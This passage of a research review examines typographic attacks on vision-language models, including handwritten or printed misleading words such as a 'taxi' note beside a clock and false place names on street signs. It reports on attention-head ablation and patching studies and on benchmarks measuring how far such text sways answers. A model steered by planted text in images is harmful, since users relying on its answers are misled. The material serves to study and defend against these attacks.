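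These results are also evidence against the idea that a model's design determines how deep in the network it reads text. Both models receive all their image tokens at the input, like Phi-4 and InternVL, but they still need those tokens in the second half of the network to read text. The two methods measure different things, though, because Steinberg and Gal altered the text information in every token, while Shi and colleagues found the layers at which the model still needs the image.

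Huangfu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieval to Recognition*, tested the direct route more precisely. They made pairs of images that differed in a single character and had Qwen2-VL-2B transcribe one image from each pair. Just before the model wrote that character, they took the value vectors that a small set of attention heads used at the patches containing it and replaced them with those from the other image. They left the heads' attention weights unchanged. If these heads carry the character's identity from the image to the answer, the model's score for the other character should rise.

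It rose in all 184 pairs of text images. The difference between the two characters' scores shifted by 4.48 on average, which multiplies the odds of the other character against the original by about 88 (e^4.48). Random sets of heads from the same layers produced a shift of 0.66. Replacing the values at unrelated patches produced a shift of only 0.004, so these heads pass on what is at the place the model is reading.

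Even so, the patch never made the model write the other character. The original character's lead was larger than the shift, so the rest of its support must have come through other heads or from information that had moved to other tokens earlier. The direct route carries much of the written text, but the experiment doesn't show that it carries all of it.

Shi and colleagues' swaps and Huangfu and colleagues' patches both involved transcription, where the written text is the answer. A typographic attack usually comes with a question about an object, so the word may take a different route. When the prompt lists possible answers, as it did for the clock with the "taxi" note, the question's tokens play a larger part in recognising the object. The note could then influence the answer through the typed option "taxi" as well as directly. Patching the note's tokens and the question's tokens separately,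 using one run with a legible note and another with a blank one, would show how much of the attack passes through each group.

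## The attention heads that copy text from image to answer

When a generative VLM transcribes a sign, some attention heads in its language model, called OCR heads, have to find the image tokens that show the next piece of text and pass on what those tokens hold. Text-only language models have heads that do something similar with typed words, called retrieval heads. Researchers disagree about whether OCR heads are a separate set or mostly retrieval heads with a second use. If a model uses the same heads for typed text and text in images, it may treat a misleading word in an image much like a word in the typed prompt.

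### Retrieval heads in text-only models

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, found these heads with a needle-in-a-haystack test. They hid a short sentence (the needle) in a long, unrelated text and asked the models a question that only the needle answers. One needle was a statement that the best way to spend a sunny day in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park. They chose needles the models could not know from training, so a correct answer had to come from the text.

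As the model writes each token, a head scores a hit if the input token that gets most of its attention is part of the needle and is the same as the token being written. If k is the set of tokens in the needle and g is the set that the head copied in this way, then

retrieval score = |g ∩ k| / |k|

where the bars stand for the number of tokens in a set. A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and the needle at ten different depths. They called a head a retrieval head if its average was above 0.1. Only about 3–6% of heads qualified, and 45–73% never copied a single token.

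A high score shows that a head attended to the right word at the right moment, but the model might not need that head. To test this, the researchers switched off the highest-scoring heads. With 50 of them off, about 5% of all heads, every model's score on the test fell below 50%, while switching off random heads did much less damage. The models still wrote fluent sentences, such as one recommending a visit to the Golden Gate Bridge. With fewer heads off, a model often gave only part of the needle, such as the sandwich but not the park.

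### Scoring heads that read images

The retrieval score can't be applied directly to images because it checks whether the attended token equals the one the model writes, and an image token isn't a word. Baek, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?*, replaced this check with one based on location. They rendered texts containing a needle or a sentence such as "the passkey is 7318" as 2 to 12 images, and recorded a box around each character of the answer.

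A patch counts as an evidence patch if it overlaps one of these boxes enough. The overlap is the area they share divided by the total area they cover, and the threshold is 0.1. If a 14 × 14 pixel patch and a 10 × 20 pixel character box share 10 × 14 pixels, the overlap is 140 / (196 + 200 − 140) = 0.55, so the patch counts. If they share only 10 × 3 pixels, the overlap is 30 / 366 = 0.08, which is below the threshold.

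A head scores a hit when the model writes a token of the answer and the position with most of the head's attention is an evidence patch. The OCR score is the share of the answer's tokens for which this happens. Suppose the model writes 7318 one digit at a time, and one head attends as follows:

| Digit being written | Where the head attends most | Hit? |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Patch showing the 7 | Yes |
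| 3 | Patch showing the 7 | Yes |
| 1 | A word in the question | No |
| 8 | Patch showing the 8 | Yes |

The OCR score is 3/4 = 0.75. The second hit came from the wrong digit, but it still counts because the rule allows any evidence patch, not just the one showing the digit being written.

Baek and colleagues ran 1,200 tests per model. They classified an attention head as an OCR head if it scored above 0.1 in at least 10% of the tests and averaged above 0.1 overall.

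### Evidence for separate heads

On average, 91% more heads qualified when the text was in an image than when it was typed. Baek and colleagues compared the two sets of heads using Jaccard similarity, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The similarity was 0.347 for Qwen2-VL-7B and 0.133 for InternVL2-8B, and they concluded that the two kinds of head are clearly distinct.

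They also found that OCR heads behave more consistently than retrieval heads. An OCR head that scored a hit on any part of an answer usually scored hits on most of it, whereas retrieval heads often copied only some of the tokens. The scoring rule may explain part of this. A head that attends to the first digit of a passkey throughout the answer gets a full OCR score, but a head that did the same with typed text would get credit for only one token.

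The masking experiment is better evidence because it tests whether the model needs these heads. The table gives the model's F1 scores with 20 heads switched off. F1 measures how well the words in the model's answer match those in the correct answer. The first two datasets contain questions about images of documents, and the last two contain questions about passages entered as text.

| Model and heads switched off | DocVQA | Multi-page DocVQA | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
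|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, OCR heads | 59.7 | 47.7 | 56.8 | 47.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, retrieval heads | 67.1 | 62.4 | 36.4 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, random heads | 75.1 | 67.7 | 57.3 | 48.9 |
| InternVL2-8B, OCR heads | 24.2 | 20.7 | 56.6 | 34.8 |
| InternVL2-8B, retrieval heads | 38.2 | 36.1 | 58.9 | 25.7 |
| InternVL2-8B, random heads | 38.3 | 34.6 | 57.6 | 33.5 |

With all heads on, Qwen2-VL-7B scored 76.3 on DocVQA and InternVL2-8B scored 39.1. In both models, turning off the OCR heads made them worse at reading text in images but hardly affected how well they read typed passages. Turning off the retrieval heads had different effects in the two models. It lowered Qwen2-VL-7B's DocVQA score by 9.2 points, far more than turning off random heads did, so some of the retrieval heads must also help with text in images. In InternVL2-8B, it made no difference to reading text in images.

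Another measurement supports the same conclusion for Qwen2-VL-7B. Baek and colleagues had the model reason in writing about text in an image before it answered, so that it first read from the image and then copied from its own reasoning. The top ten retrieval heads averaged 0.47 on the retrieval score, which measures copying from typed text, and 0.29 on the OCR score, which measures reading from the image. The top ten OCR heads averaged 0.40 on the OCR score and 0.01 on the retrieval score. In this model, the strongest retrieval heads work with both kinds of text, and some other heads work only with text in images.

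Baek and colleagues also looked for heads that respond to particular characters. The characters "1" and "i" shared four of their top five heads, and "9", "g" and "q" shared three. They take this as a sign that the heads encode the shapes of letters. But two of the shared heads appear in both groups, and these may simply be strong OCR heads for any character.

### Evidence for shared heads

Huangfu and colleagues reached a different conclusion by having models transcribe whole passages, tables and formulas. In this task, the model has to find the next piece of text repeatedly until it has written everything out, rather than search for one answer.

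Under their stricter scoring rule, a head scored a hit only if it attended most to a patch showing the exact token the model was writing, so the head in the 7318 example would score 0.5 instead of 0.75. They identified retrieval heads separately, using Wu and colleagues' typed test.

Qwen2-VL-2B has 336 heads in its language model. Its top 20 OCR heads and top 20 retrieval heads shared 13 heads for text, 17 for tables and 15 for formulas, while two random sets of 20 would share about one. The rank correlation between the two orderings of all 336 heads was 0.846 for text, 0.886 for tables and 0.677 for formulas. Qwen3-VL-2B gave similar results, with 13 to 15 shared heads.

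Switching off either set of heads also damaged the task associated with the other set. Switching off Qwen2-VL-2B's top 20 retrieval heads raised the edits needed to correct its transcriptions from 11% of the text's length to 62%. Switching off its top 20 OCR heads for text reduced its recall of typed needles from 0.91 to 0.36.

This cross-damage is weaker evidence than it seems. If 13 of the 20 heads are the same, removing either set removes those 13 and almost guarantees some damage to both tasks. Removing the heads that appear on only one list would have been more informative. The effect was also weaker in the newer model, Qwen3-VL-2B, where removing the top 20 OCR heads left recall of typed needles unchanged. Removing 27 lowered recall from 1.00 to 0.41 with the heads for tables, 0.34 with those for formulas, and only 0.97 with those for ordinary text.

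Huangfu and colleagues tested whether the heads that qualified for both tasks matter for vision in general rather than for reading in particular. They removed these heads from Qwen2-VL-2B and ran it on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if a named object is in a picture. Accuracy fell by at most 0.56 points, not significantly more than when random heads were removed from the same layers.

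### What a head passes on from a character

The value-patching experiment by Huangfu and colleagues, which swapped a single character's content without changing where the heads attended, used the heads on both top-20 lists. It therefore tests what the shared heads copy. For each pair of images A and B, the researchers changed each head's output for image A to

new output = output for A + W_O · Σ_j a_A(j) · (v_B(j) − v_A(j))

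Here j indexes the patches showing the character, a_A(j) is the head's attention to patch j in image A, and v_A(j) and v_B(j) are the value vectors at that patch in images A and B.

In one pair, image A read "Score = 3" and image B read "Score = 8". Before the change, the model's score for "8" was 11.875 below its score for "3", or odds of about 1 to 144,000. Afterwards, the gap was 6.75, or odds of about 1 to 850. Changing random heads in the same layers narrowed the gap by only 0.44.

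The experiment produced an average shift of 4.476 for text (0.658 with random heads), and shifts of 2.425 for tables (0.812) and 2.498 for formulas (0.168). Heads that copy typed words therefore also carry the identity of pictured characters. Huangfu and colleagues did not make the corresponding swap in typed text, so it is unclear whether the heads pass on typed and pictured characters in the same form.

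Feucht and colleagues scored heads by their outputs instead of by where they attend. Just before a model transcribed a word, they projected each head's output onto the vocabulary and measured the probability of the correct word. When they set the top 10% of heads to their average outputs, all four models they tested lost the ability to transcribe. Doing the same to random late-layer heads did less damage. Removing the 93 heads that Steinberg and Gal selected by their attention to text lowered reading scores by only 8.2 points. The models and tasks differ, but the contrast suggests that attention to text is a poor way to identify the heads that copy it.

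The heads that Feucht and colleagues found can handle more than letters. When they redirected these heads to a bird's wing, Qwen3-VL-8B wrote "feathers". They also compared the set with 11 "filter heads" from Qwen3-1.7B, the text-only model on which Qwen3-VL-2B is built. Filter heads pick out items in typed text that fit a request. Six of the 11 were among the top 10% in Qwen3-VL-2B, compared with about one expected by chance. Qwen3-VL-2B seems to have reused heads that already selected typed words.

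### What OCR training changes

Two general models kept most of their top OCR heads after Huangfu and colleagues fine-tuned them on 12,000 OCR examples. Qwen2-VL-2B kept 18 of its top 20 for each kind of content (text, tables and formulas). Qwen3-VL-2B kept 17 for text, 20 for tables and 19 for formulas. The rank correlations over all heads before and after fine-tuning were between 0.874 and 0.942. If OCR heads were a separate mechanism, this training might have created new ones.

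Training changed how much individual heads contributed. In Qwen2-VL-2B, some heads gained and others lost, and the top 20 heads' share of all heads' combined OCR scores for text rose from 69.0% to 72.1%. A model's dependence on its top heads could change more than the heads' OCR scores did. Before training, removing Qwen3-VL-2B's top 20 heads for tables lowered its table score by 0.280 on a scale from 0 to 1, hardly more than the 0.255 drop from removing random heads in the same layers. After training, removing the top heads lowered the score by 0.436, and removing random heads lowered it by 0.052.

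This light training adjusted a small add-on to the weights in two passes over the data, so new heads had little opportunity to form. Models built specifically for OCR also depend on few heads. Removing 20 of the 256 heads in one of them, GLM-OCR, lowered its table score from 0.964 to 0.061, while removing random heads lowered it to 0.932. But Huangfu and colleagues had no earlier, general version of GLM-OCR to compare it with, so heavier training could still have changed which heads the model uses to read text.

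### Why the two studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how the two papers measure overlap. In Huangfu and colleagues' comparison for text, 13 heads in Qwen2-VL-2B passed the threshold for OCR heads and 31 passed the one for retrieval heads, and 12 heads passed both. They report this as 92% of the OCR heads being retrieval heads. The Jaccard similarity of the same two sets is

12 / (13 + 31 − 12) = 0.375,

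which is close to the 0.347 that Baek and colleagues took as a sign of distinct heads in Qwen2-VL-7B.

The Jaccard similarity is low whenever one set is much larger than the other, even if the larger contains nearly all of the smaller. Baek and colleagues found about 1.9 times as many OCR heads as retrieval heads on average. If that ratio held in Qwen2-VL-7B, a similarity of 0.347 would mean about three quarters of its retrieval heads were also OCR heads. The same calculation gives about a third for InternVL2-8B, so the choice of measure can't explain that model's low overlap.

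The scoring rules probably matter too. A rule that accepts any evidence patch also counts heads that find the passkey without following its characters, which would increase the number of OCR heads. This fits the results of the two studies, where the looser rule gave nearly twice as many OCR heads as retrieval heads, while the stricter one gave fewer OCR heads for text than retrieval heads (13 against 31 in Qwen2-VL-2B and 27 against 30 in Qwen3-VL-2B).

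Kadir and Sonntag (2026) measured how much such choices matter in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* They ranked the heads of Qwen3-VL-8B by attention to a particular object or comic panel. Two random halves of the same data gave top-100 lists with 96–99 heads in common. When they measured attention from different tokens, such as the last token of the prompt instead of the question's tokens, the lists typically had only 49 in common. The figures for text may differ, but changing the scoring method alone can reduce the overlap to about half.

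Model size is a less convincing explanation. A model with 2 billion parameters has fewer heads than one with 7 or 8 billion and might have to share them more. But Li, Wang and colleagues (*Can Retrieval Heads See Images?*, 2026) found extensive sharing in six models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They gave the models the same needle either as typed text or as an image of that text, and selected the 5% of heads that attended to it most. On average, 79% of the selected heads were the same in both formats. The overlap was 51% between typed needles and ordinary pictures. Which heads attend to the needle most therefore seems to depend more on its content than on whether it is text or pixels.

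Li and colleagues measured attention from the question's tokens, though, so the heads they identified may be better at finding the needle than at copying it. Finding and copying can involve different heads. In *VERA*, Pei, Li and colleagues (2026) switched off five heads in Qwen3-VL-8B that attended to the relevant passage of a rendered document. This lowered F1 on four question-answering datasets by an average of 4.1 points, compared with 0.5 for five OCR heads and 0.7 for five random heads. Five is a small number of heads, and removing five OCR heads also had little effect in Baek and colleagues' experiment, where it lowered Qwen2-VL-7B's DocVQA score by 2.2 points. Heads that locate objects differ from both OCR and retrieval heads. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that removing object-locating heads damaged a model's ability to mark a described object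 far more than removing OCR or retrieval heads did.

The difference in tasks makes the disagreement harder to explain. Baek and colleagues compared typed and pictured versions of the same kind of test, while Huangfu and colleagues compared searching for a needle with transcribing a page. The less similar tasks shared more heads, though one would expect them to share fewer.

The results suggest that the Qwen models have a large shared core of heads, with additional heads that work mainly on pictured text. InternVL2-8B is the best evidence for separate heads, but it scored only 39.1 on DocVQA to begin with, so it may have been reading poorly in that set-up.

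To test whether the same heads copy typed text and text in images, researchers could give one model the same passages in both forms. They would score heads by whether they attend to the exact token being written, then select the same number for an OCR list from the image condition and a retrieval list from the typed condition. They would then separately remove the heads on both lists, those only on the OCR list and those only on the retrieval list. If copying is mostly shared, removing the first group should damage both tasks, and removing either of the others should do little. If OCR heads are separate, removing the OCR-only group should stop the model from reading text in images but not from copying typed text. Researchers would need to compare each removal with the removal of many random sets of heads from the same layers. Kadir and Sonntag found that the effects of single random sets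 can vary widely, at least when researchers steer the heads' attention instead of removing them.

### What sharing would mean for misleading text

If the same heads copy text from both images and prompts, the language model may process a word in an image much like a typed one once it has located the characters. A head attending to the patches that show "taxi" would add a vector that makes "taxi" more likely, as it would for the same word in the prompt. Later layers might then have little information about where the word came from, although the vectors could still encode some of it. This is an inference from experiments on transcription, and nobody seems to have tested OCR heads in the language model under a typographic attack.

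In the closest work, Liu and colleagues intervened earlier in the network. When they tested generative VLMs, they switched off text-reading heads in the vision encoder for all patch tokens, before the image reached the language model.

If the same heads copy both pictured and typed words, it would also be harder to block the pictured words without affecting the typed ones. In Qwen2-VL-2B, removing the OCR heads for text cut recall of typed needles by more than half. But in Qwen2-VL-7B, removing 20 OCR heads lowered the score on typed Natural Questions passages only from 58.0 to 56.8. Whether developers could suppress these heads without damaging the model's use of its prompt would depend on which result is typical.

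Even shared heads would not copy every word in a picture. Feucht and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-2B a subtitled cartoon frame showing a mouse and examined the two heads with the highest OCR scores. Both heads attended to the subtitle when the researchers asked for a transcription, but to the mouse when they asked which animal was in the picture. A misleading note would have to draw these heads away from the object the question is about.

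Heads that copy a word into the output may matter less when the model picks from lettered options than when it names the object in its own words. In the example of the clock and the "taxi" note, the model chose between (a) and (b), so it never had to write "taxi". Researchers could test this by asking a model both kinds of question about an image with a misleading note, then replacing the heads' value vectors at the note with those from a blank note. If the answer returned to "clock" only when the model had to name the object, the copying heads would be responsible for that form of the attack, and the multiple-choice form would depend on another mechanism.

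## What models answer when the written words contradict the scene

The photograph of the clock beside the "taxi" note is one of 1,162 in the SCAM dataset. Nine people took them at home, in shops and on the street. The photographs cover 660 object labels and 206 handwritten words.

Westerhoff and colleagues made two copies of every photograph. In the cleaned copy, they hid the word, as in the clock example, and left the rest of the picture unchanged. In the synthetic copy, they put the word back in a standard computer font. A model then chooses between the object and the word, so accuracy below 50% means it picks the word more often than the object.

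Handwritten text lowered the average accuracy of 99 contrastive models by 26 points, and text in a computer font lowered it by 36. The accuracy of the best version of OpenAI's CLIP fell from 99.2% on the cleaned copies to 33.9% on the handwritten ones. Accuracy also fell as the note took up more of the picture.

Many experiments use computer-rendered words because they are easy to produce, and SCAM compares their effect with that of handwriting. The average contrastive model chose the handwritten word in 359 photographs, and computer-rendered words also misled it in 341 of those. For generative VLMs, the overlap was only 201 of 325, although both kinds of text caused a similar number of errors. A test with computer-rendered words therefore gives a fair estimate of how often handwriting misleads a generative VLM, but it predicts poorly which photographs will do so.

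### One architecture, thirteen training sets

Training data can make a large difference even when the network is the same. The table shows accuracy on the handwritten photographs for versions of one vision transformer, ViT-B with 16-pixel patches, trained on different data. All of these versions scored at least 97.5% on the cleaned copies.

| Training data | Accuracy with handwritten word |
|---|---|
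| CommonPool, captions related to ImageNet categories | 91.8% |
| CommonPool, images similar to ImageNet's | 91.0% |
| CommonPool, basic filter | 90.1% |
| CommonPool, unfiltered | 88.7% |
| DataComp, large | 80.1% |
| CommonPool, LAION's filter | 79.2% |
| CommonPool, filtered by CLIP score | 71.2% |
| LAION-2B | 69.2% |
| LAION-400M | 69.0% |
| DataComp, extra large | 68.4% |
| MetaCLIP, full | 60.8% |
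| MetaCLIP, 400 million pairs | 58.7% |
| OpenAI's data | 39.7% |

The CommonPool rows are the most informative because those models all trained on about a billion samples from the same pool. Keeping only the image-caption pairs that OpenAI's CLIP scored as good matches lowered the score by 17.6 points compared with no filter. The same filter lowered the score of the larger ViT-L, trained on about 13 billion samples, by 17.1 points. The likely reason is that CLIP gives higher scores to captions that repeat words in the image, an effect Lin and colleagues measured.

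The amount of training matters too. The extra-large DataComp model trained on about ten times as many samples as the large one and scored 11.7 points lower. Models trained on only 13 million or 128 million samples did about as well with the handwritten word as without it. One of them scored 89.8% on the cleaned copies and 90.6% on the handwritten ones. Park and colleagues found that reading emerges after roughly 200 million samples, so these models had probably not learned to read. A high SCAM score alone therefore doesn't show whether a model disregards the handwritten word or can't read it.

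The effect of architecture is less certain. Models with smaller patches tended to do worse, perhaps because smaller patches capture letters in more detail. With OpenAI's data, ViT-B scored 60.8% with 32-pixel patches and 39.7% with 16-pixel patches. Westerhoff and colleagues also report that SigLIP models averaged 75.8%, compared with 69.0% for CLIP models trained on the same data, but each average covers only two models. Nearly all of the difference came from the larger pair (73.9% and 61.4%), while the smaller pair differed by one point (77.7% and 76.7%). Across all 99 models, the number of parameters had no visible relation to how much misleading text hurt performance.

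### Do larger language models help?

Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that generative VLMs with larger language models resist misleading words better. These are their results:

| Model | Cleaned copy | Handwritten word |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA-1.6 13B | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| LLaVA with Llama 3 8B | 98.1% | 39.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.2% | 58.1% |
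| Gemma 3 12B | 99.1% | 52.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 98.9% | 71.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2% | 88.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.4% | 84.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

The largest LLaVA and Gemma models did much better than the smaller ones, but performance did not improve steadily with size. LLaVA gained nothing between 7 and 13 billion parameters, and Gemma lost six points between 4 and 12 billion. Gemma's drop also appeared on RTA-100 and PAINT, the two older sets of photographs with misleading words, so it is unlikely to be due to a quirk of one dataset.

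Models of different sizes also differ in other ways. In *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions*, Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2024) list the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.6 as using the language model Vicuna and the 34-billion version as using Yi, so the jump between them could come from Yi's training as much as from its size. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 version of LLaVA scored 19 points below the 7-billion version. On Cheng and colleagues' own test, misleading text lowered LLaVA-1.6's score by 32.8 points at 13 billion parameters and 16.3 at 34 billion, but it lowered the score of MiniGPT4-v2, which uses a 7-billion-parameter language model, by only 5.5. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so those two results can't show whether size explains the difference.

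The LLaVA results show that a model with a weak encoder can usually answer correctly. All four LLaVA models in the table use OpenAI's 336-pixel CLIP encoder, which scored only 33.9% when it had to choose between captions by itself. The 34-billion-parameter model still chose the object 84.9% of the time, so the encoder's output must have contained plenty of information about the object.

Swapping the encoder confirms that contrastive models' scores don't carry over directly to VLMs. Westerhoff and colleagues trained a LLaVA-1.5 model with an encoder that scored 74.8% on SCAM when tested by itself. The resulting VLM scored 45.5%, compared with 54.7% for the original. It was also worse on the cleaned copies, so the note lowered the two models' scores by similar amounts, 44 and 42 points. The experiment used one small language model and no tuning, but the result is plausible because LLaVA receives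 the patch tokens instead of the summary vector.

### How visible the word is

Cheng and colleagues had earlier measured what makes a misleading word effective. Their dataset, TypoD, has a base set of 1,570 images and covers object recognition, colour naming, counting and questions that need everyday knowledge. They printed a wrong answer on each image and had the models choose from lettered options that included it. LLaVA-1.5's overall accuracy fell from 87.3% to 45.2%. Its accuracy on object recognition fell most, from 97.8% to 35.6%.

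Larger and more opaque letters reduced accuracy more. LLaVA-1.5 recognised 81.2% of objects when the printed word was 3 pixels high, 61.0% at 6 pixels and 40.0% at 15 pixels. Raising the opacity from 20% to 60% lowered accuracy from 97.6% to 50.8%. InstructBLIP, another generative VLM, was hardly affected until the letters reached 12 pixels. LLaVA-1.5 takes larger images than most models of its time, which may have let it read smaller print.

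The word's position affected LLaVA-1.5 much more than InstructBLIP. LLaVA-1.5 scored between 59.0% and 63.4% with the word in a corner, but as low as 39.2% with it near the centre, perhaps partly because the word covered some of the object. Across letter colours, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy ranged from 37.8% with yellow to 58.8% with dark orange, and the attack lowered accuracy with every colour.

Whether a person can see text only roughly predicts whether a model will read it. For *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (2026), İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues made 300 images in which each letter position held two letters, one drawn in thin outline and the other in soft shading. People read 96.3% of the shaded texts in full. Six models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, read most of the outlined texts but at most 1% of the shaded ones, even when the prompt explained that each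 image held two texts. When the researchers shrank the images to 64 by 64 pixels, the outlines vanished and the models read 94–100% of the shaded texts, so resizing an image can change which text a model reads.

### Which question the model is answering

A contrastive model has to summarise a picture before it receives any question about it. The user may want the object identified or the text read, and nothing in the image indicates which. Menon, Chandratreya and Vondrick call this problem task bias in a 2024 paper. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SIGNPOST-BENCH*, summarise that paper's finding as systematic competition between reading scene text, recognising objects and recognising actions. On this view, a CLIP model that matches the clock to "taxi" has done one of its tasks correctly, but not the one the user wanted.

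Cheng and colleagues make a related argument about why CLIP and generative VLMs fail differently. Shown a cat with "dog" printed on it, CLIP chose the caption for a dog, while LLaVA, which uses the same kind of encoder, could tell the animal and the word apart. The researchers then added two more specific captions to CLIP's original choices of "an image of a cat" and "an image of a dog": a cat with the word "dog" on it, and a dog with the word "dog" on it. On 500 images, the extra captions improved accuracy by 30% for the smaller CLIP model and 58% for the larger one.

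Similarity scores can explain the improvement. Both of the longer captions mention the written word, so the spelling raises their scores by about the same amount, and the pictured animal determines which caption scores higher. This supports Materzyńska and colleagues' finding that the image vector represents both the written word and the pictured animal.

Cheng and colleagues' own explanation, that richer captions redirect the vision encoder's attention towards the cat, is less convincing because CLIP's image encoder runs without access to the captions. They support it with heat maps of the regions that contribute to each match, but these show which parts of an already computed representation matter for a particular caption. LLaVA's encoder also finishes before the language model combines its output with the question, so the question can't alter its attention either.

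The Stroop test clearly shows the competition between reading a word and identifying its colour, because both use the same pixels. In the original experiment, people named the ink colours of words such as "red" printed in green. They took 110.3 seconds for 100 items, compared with 63.3 seconds for plain squares, according to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026). In *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave models ten colour words in each of ten inks. When word and ink conflicted, CLIP picked the right word 97.8% of the time but the right ink only about 20% of the time, with ten options for each. SigLIP-2 picked the right ink in 5–6% of cases. CLIP could detect the colour, since it named the ink correctly about 78% of the time when scrambled letters replaced the words.

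The wording of the question can greatly affect a generative VLM's answer. When Teker and colleagues told Qwen2-VL-7B to ignore the written word and give only the ink colour, it answered correctly for 31.1% of the images in which the two conflicted. A shorter question about the ink colour, with no instruction to ignore anything, raised this to 60.0%. Across further wordings, accuracy ranged from 24% to 97%. Some of the questions were ambiguous, since "What color is the word?" can mean the colour the word names, but asking for the ink colour is clear.

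Cheng and colleagues also found that the wording of the prompt had a large effect. Misleading text lowered LLaVA-1.6 13B's score by 32.8 points, and by 32.4 points when the prompt told the model to focus on colours, shapes and composition and then answer immediately. The drop was only 12.7 points when the model had to describe the picture in detail first. A bare warning not to fall for typographic attacks made little difference on SCAM. Describing the scene seems to help because it puts the object into words that the model can use when it answers.

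### False place names in real streets

SCAM counts an answer as simply right or wrong. Li and colleagues wanted to measure how far a false word moves an answer, so they asked 20 models for the coordinates at which a photograph was taken. Buildings, plants and road markings suggest a location, and so does the text on signs. Their benchmark contains 5,111 scenes from web photographs and street-view images, each in five versions:

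- the original photograph
- a blank version with selected text removed
- a similar version, with new text that suits the location
- a random version, with unrelated text
- an adversarial version, with the name of a real place on another continent

A language model wrote the replacement text, and an image-editing model put it in the scene. The new text was fully readable in 87.5% of the 120 edited images checked and partly readable in the rest.

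The main accuracy score gives a guess at distance d kilometres from the true location a value of

score = e^(−0.005d).

A perfect guess scores 1, and a guess 138 km away scores 0.5. A second measure, the text bias score, is the error on an edited version minus the error on the blank version. A third is the number of guesses within 50 km of the false place, and a fourth is how much closer the guess came to that place than the guess on the blank version did.

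Suppose a street is in Michigan and its sign has been edited to show the name of a town in Spain. The model's guess is 100 km from the street when the sign is blank and 1,000 km away when it shows the Spanish name. Its score falls from 0.61 to 0.007, and its text bias score is 900 km. If the second guess is only 300 km closer to the Spanish town than the first, the sign moved the guess slightly towards Spain, but most of the added error was in some other direction.

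The table shows averages over the 20 models, with scores multiplied by 100.

| Version | Accuracy score | Change in error from blank |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.1 | – |
| Blank | 37.7 | 0 km |
| Similar | 44.4 | −379 km |
| Random | 30.7 | +959 km |
| Adversarial | 29.9 | +1,577 km |

Median error rose from 282 km on the original images to 1,347 km on versions with false place names. The edit removes a true clue and adds a false one, so the increase reflects both changes. Removing the text alone lowered the accuracy score by 9.4 points, and adding the false name lowered it by another 7.8, for a total of 17.2.

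The similar text could carry real information about where the photograph was taken, because the model that wrote it usually had the correct location. The instructions for random text required a different language or script, so many of the random words were misleading clues too. For example, Thai lettering in a photograph of a Michigan street suggests Thailand even though it names no place. The results for random text therefore don't show that irrelevant words disrupt a model.

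The directional measures give better evidence that models follow the false names. Between 6.5% and 20.1% of guesses, depending on the model, landed within 50 km of the false place, which would almost never happen by chance because that place was on another continent. The rates were higher on one set of web photos (14–36%) than on Google's street-view images (1–15%). The paper reports 1,732 scenes with a usable false location, but its percentages fit a total of about 714, so the rates for individual datasets are less precise than they seem.

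A false place name usually doesn't completely determine the answer. Compared with the blank version, roughly half of guesses (44.5% to 60.6%) moved closer to the false place. Yet the average guess moved 343 to 1,926 km towards it, because some guesses moved very far.

Neither a model's accuracy on unaltered scenes nor its size fully predicts how much of its score it keeps when the signs are false. Claude Opus 4.6 kept 84% of its blank-version score when the signs carried false names, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 kept 62%. In the Qwen3-VL family, the 235-billion-parameter model kept less than the 30-billion-parameter one (74% against 85%), although it was more accurate on the original photographs. These two models come from the same family and generation, so they are a fairer test of size than the LLaVA models.

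### When trusting a sign is reasonable

A model that calls the clock a taxi is clearly wrong, because it was asked what the picture shows, the clock is in plain view, and a handwritten word on a note is hardly evidence of a vehicle. Relying on a street sign is more reasonable, because signs are put up to tell people where they are, and Li and colleagues themselves found that real signs improve the models' guesses.

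Whether to believe a sign depends on how often such signs are right. Suppose the buildings and plants make North America 20 times as likely as Spain, and a sign with this name is 50 times as likely to stand in Spain as in North America. If the two clues are independent and both places were equally likely to begin with, the odds are 50 to 20, or 2.5 to 1, in favour of Spain, so a careful person would also answer Spain. If people often tamper with signs, the name might be only five times as likely in Spain, and the odds for the same picture become 4 to 1 in favour of North America.

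The benchmark's adversarial signs are all false, so it penalises models for using them at all, even in ways that would be sensible on an ordinary street. False names lowered the accuracy score most in scenes where text is normally most useful: by 42% where the original text named a specific place, compared with 25% where the text could appear anywhere, such as global brands. A better test of judgement would also reward models for using text when it helps, as *RIO-Bench* does by including some questions where models must use the text and others where they must ignore it.

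When Li and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, the model that more often reported a conflict between the sign and the scene was less accurate. They asked each model to list the visual clues and the text clues, judge whether the two agreed, and then give coordinates. Gemini reported a conflict in 14.2% of the adversarial scenes and scored 38.3 for accuracy, while GPT-4o mini reported one in 32.8% and scored 15.1.

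A prompt that warned Gemini about conflicts didn't improve its location guesses. It detected 49.0% of the conflicts, but its accuracy score fell to 37.3 and its median error grew from 559 to 707 km. A model that detects a conflict still has to determine which clue is wrong and work out the location from the rest. These figures are averages for two older models, so they don't show whether guesses improved in the scenes where a model detected the conflict.

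### Reasoning before the answer

In both SCAM and Li and colleagues' main test, models had to answer immediately. Most current models can write out their reasoning first, which gives them a chance to compare the text with the scene but can also give a misleading word more influence.

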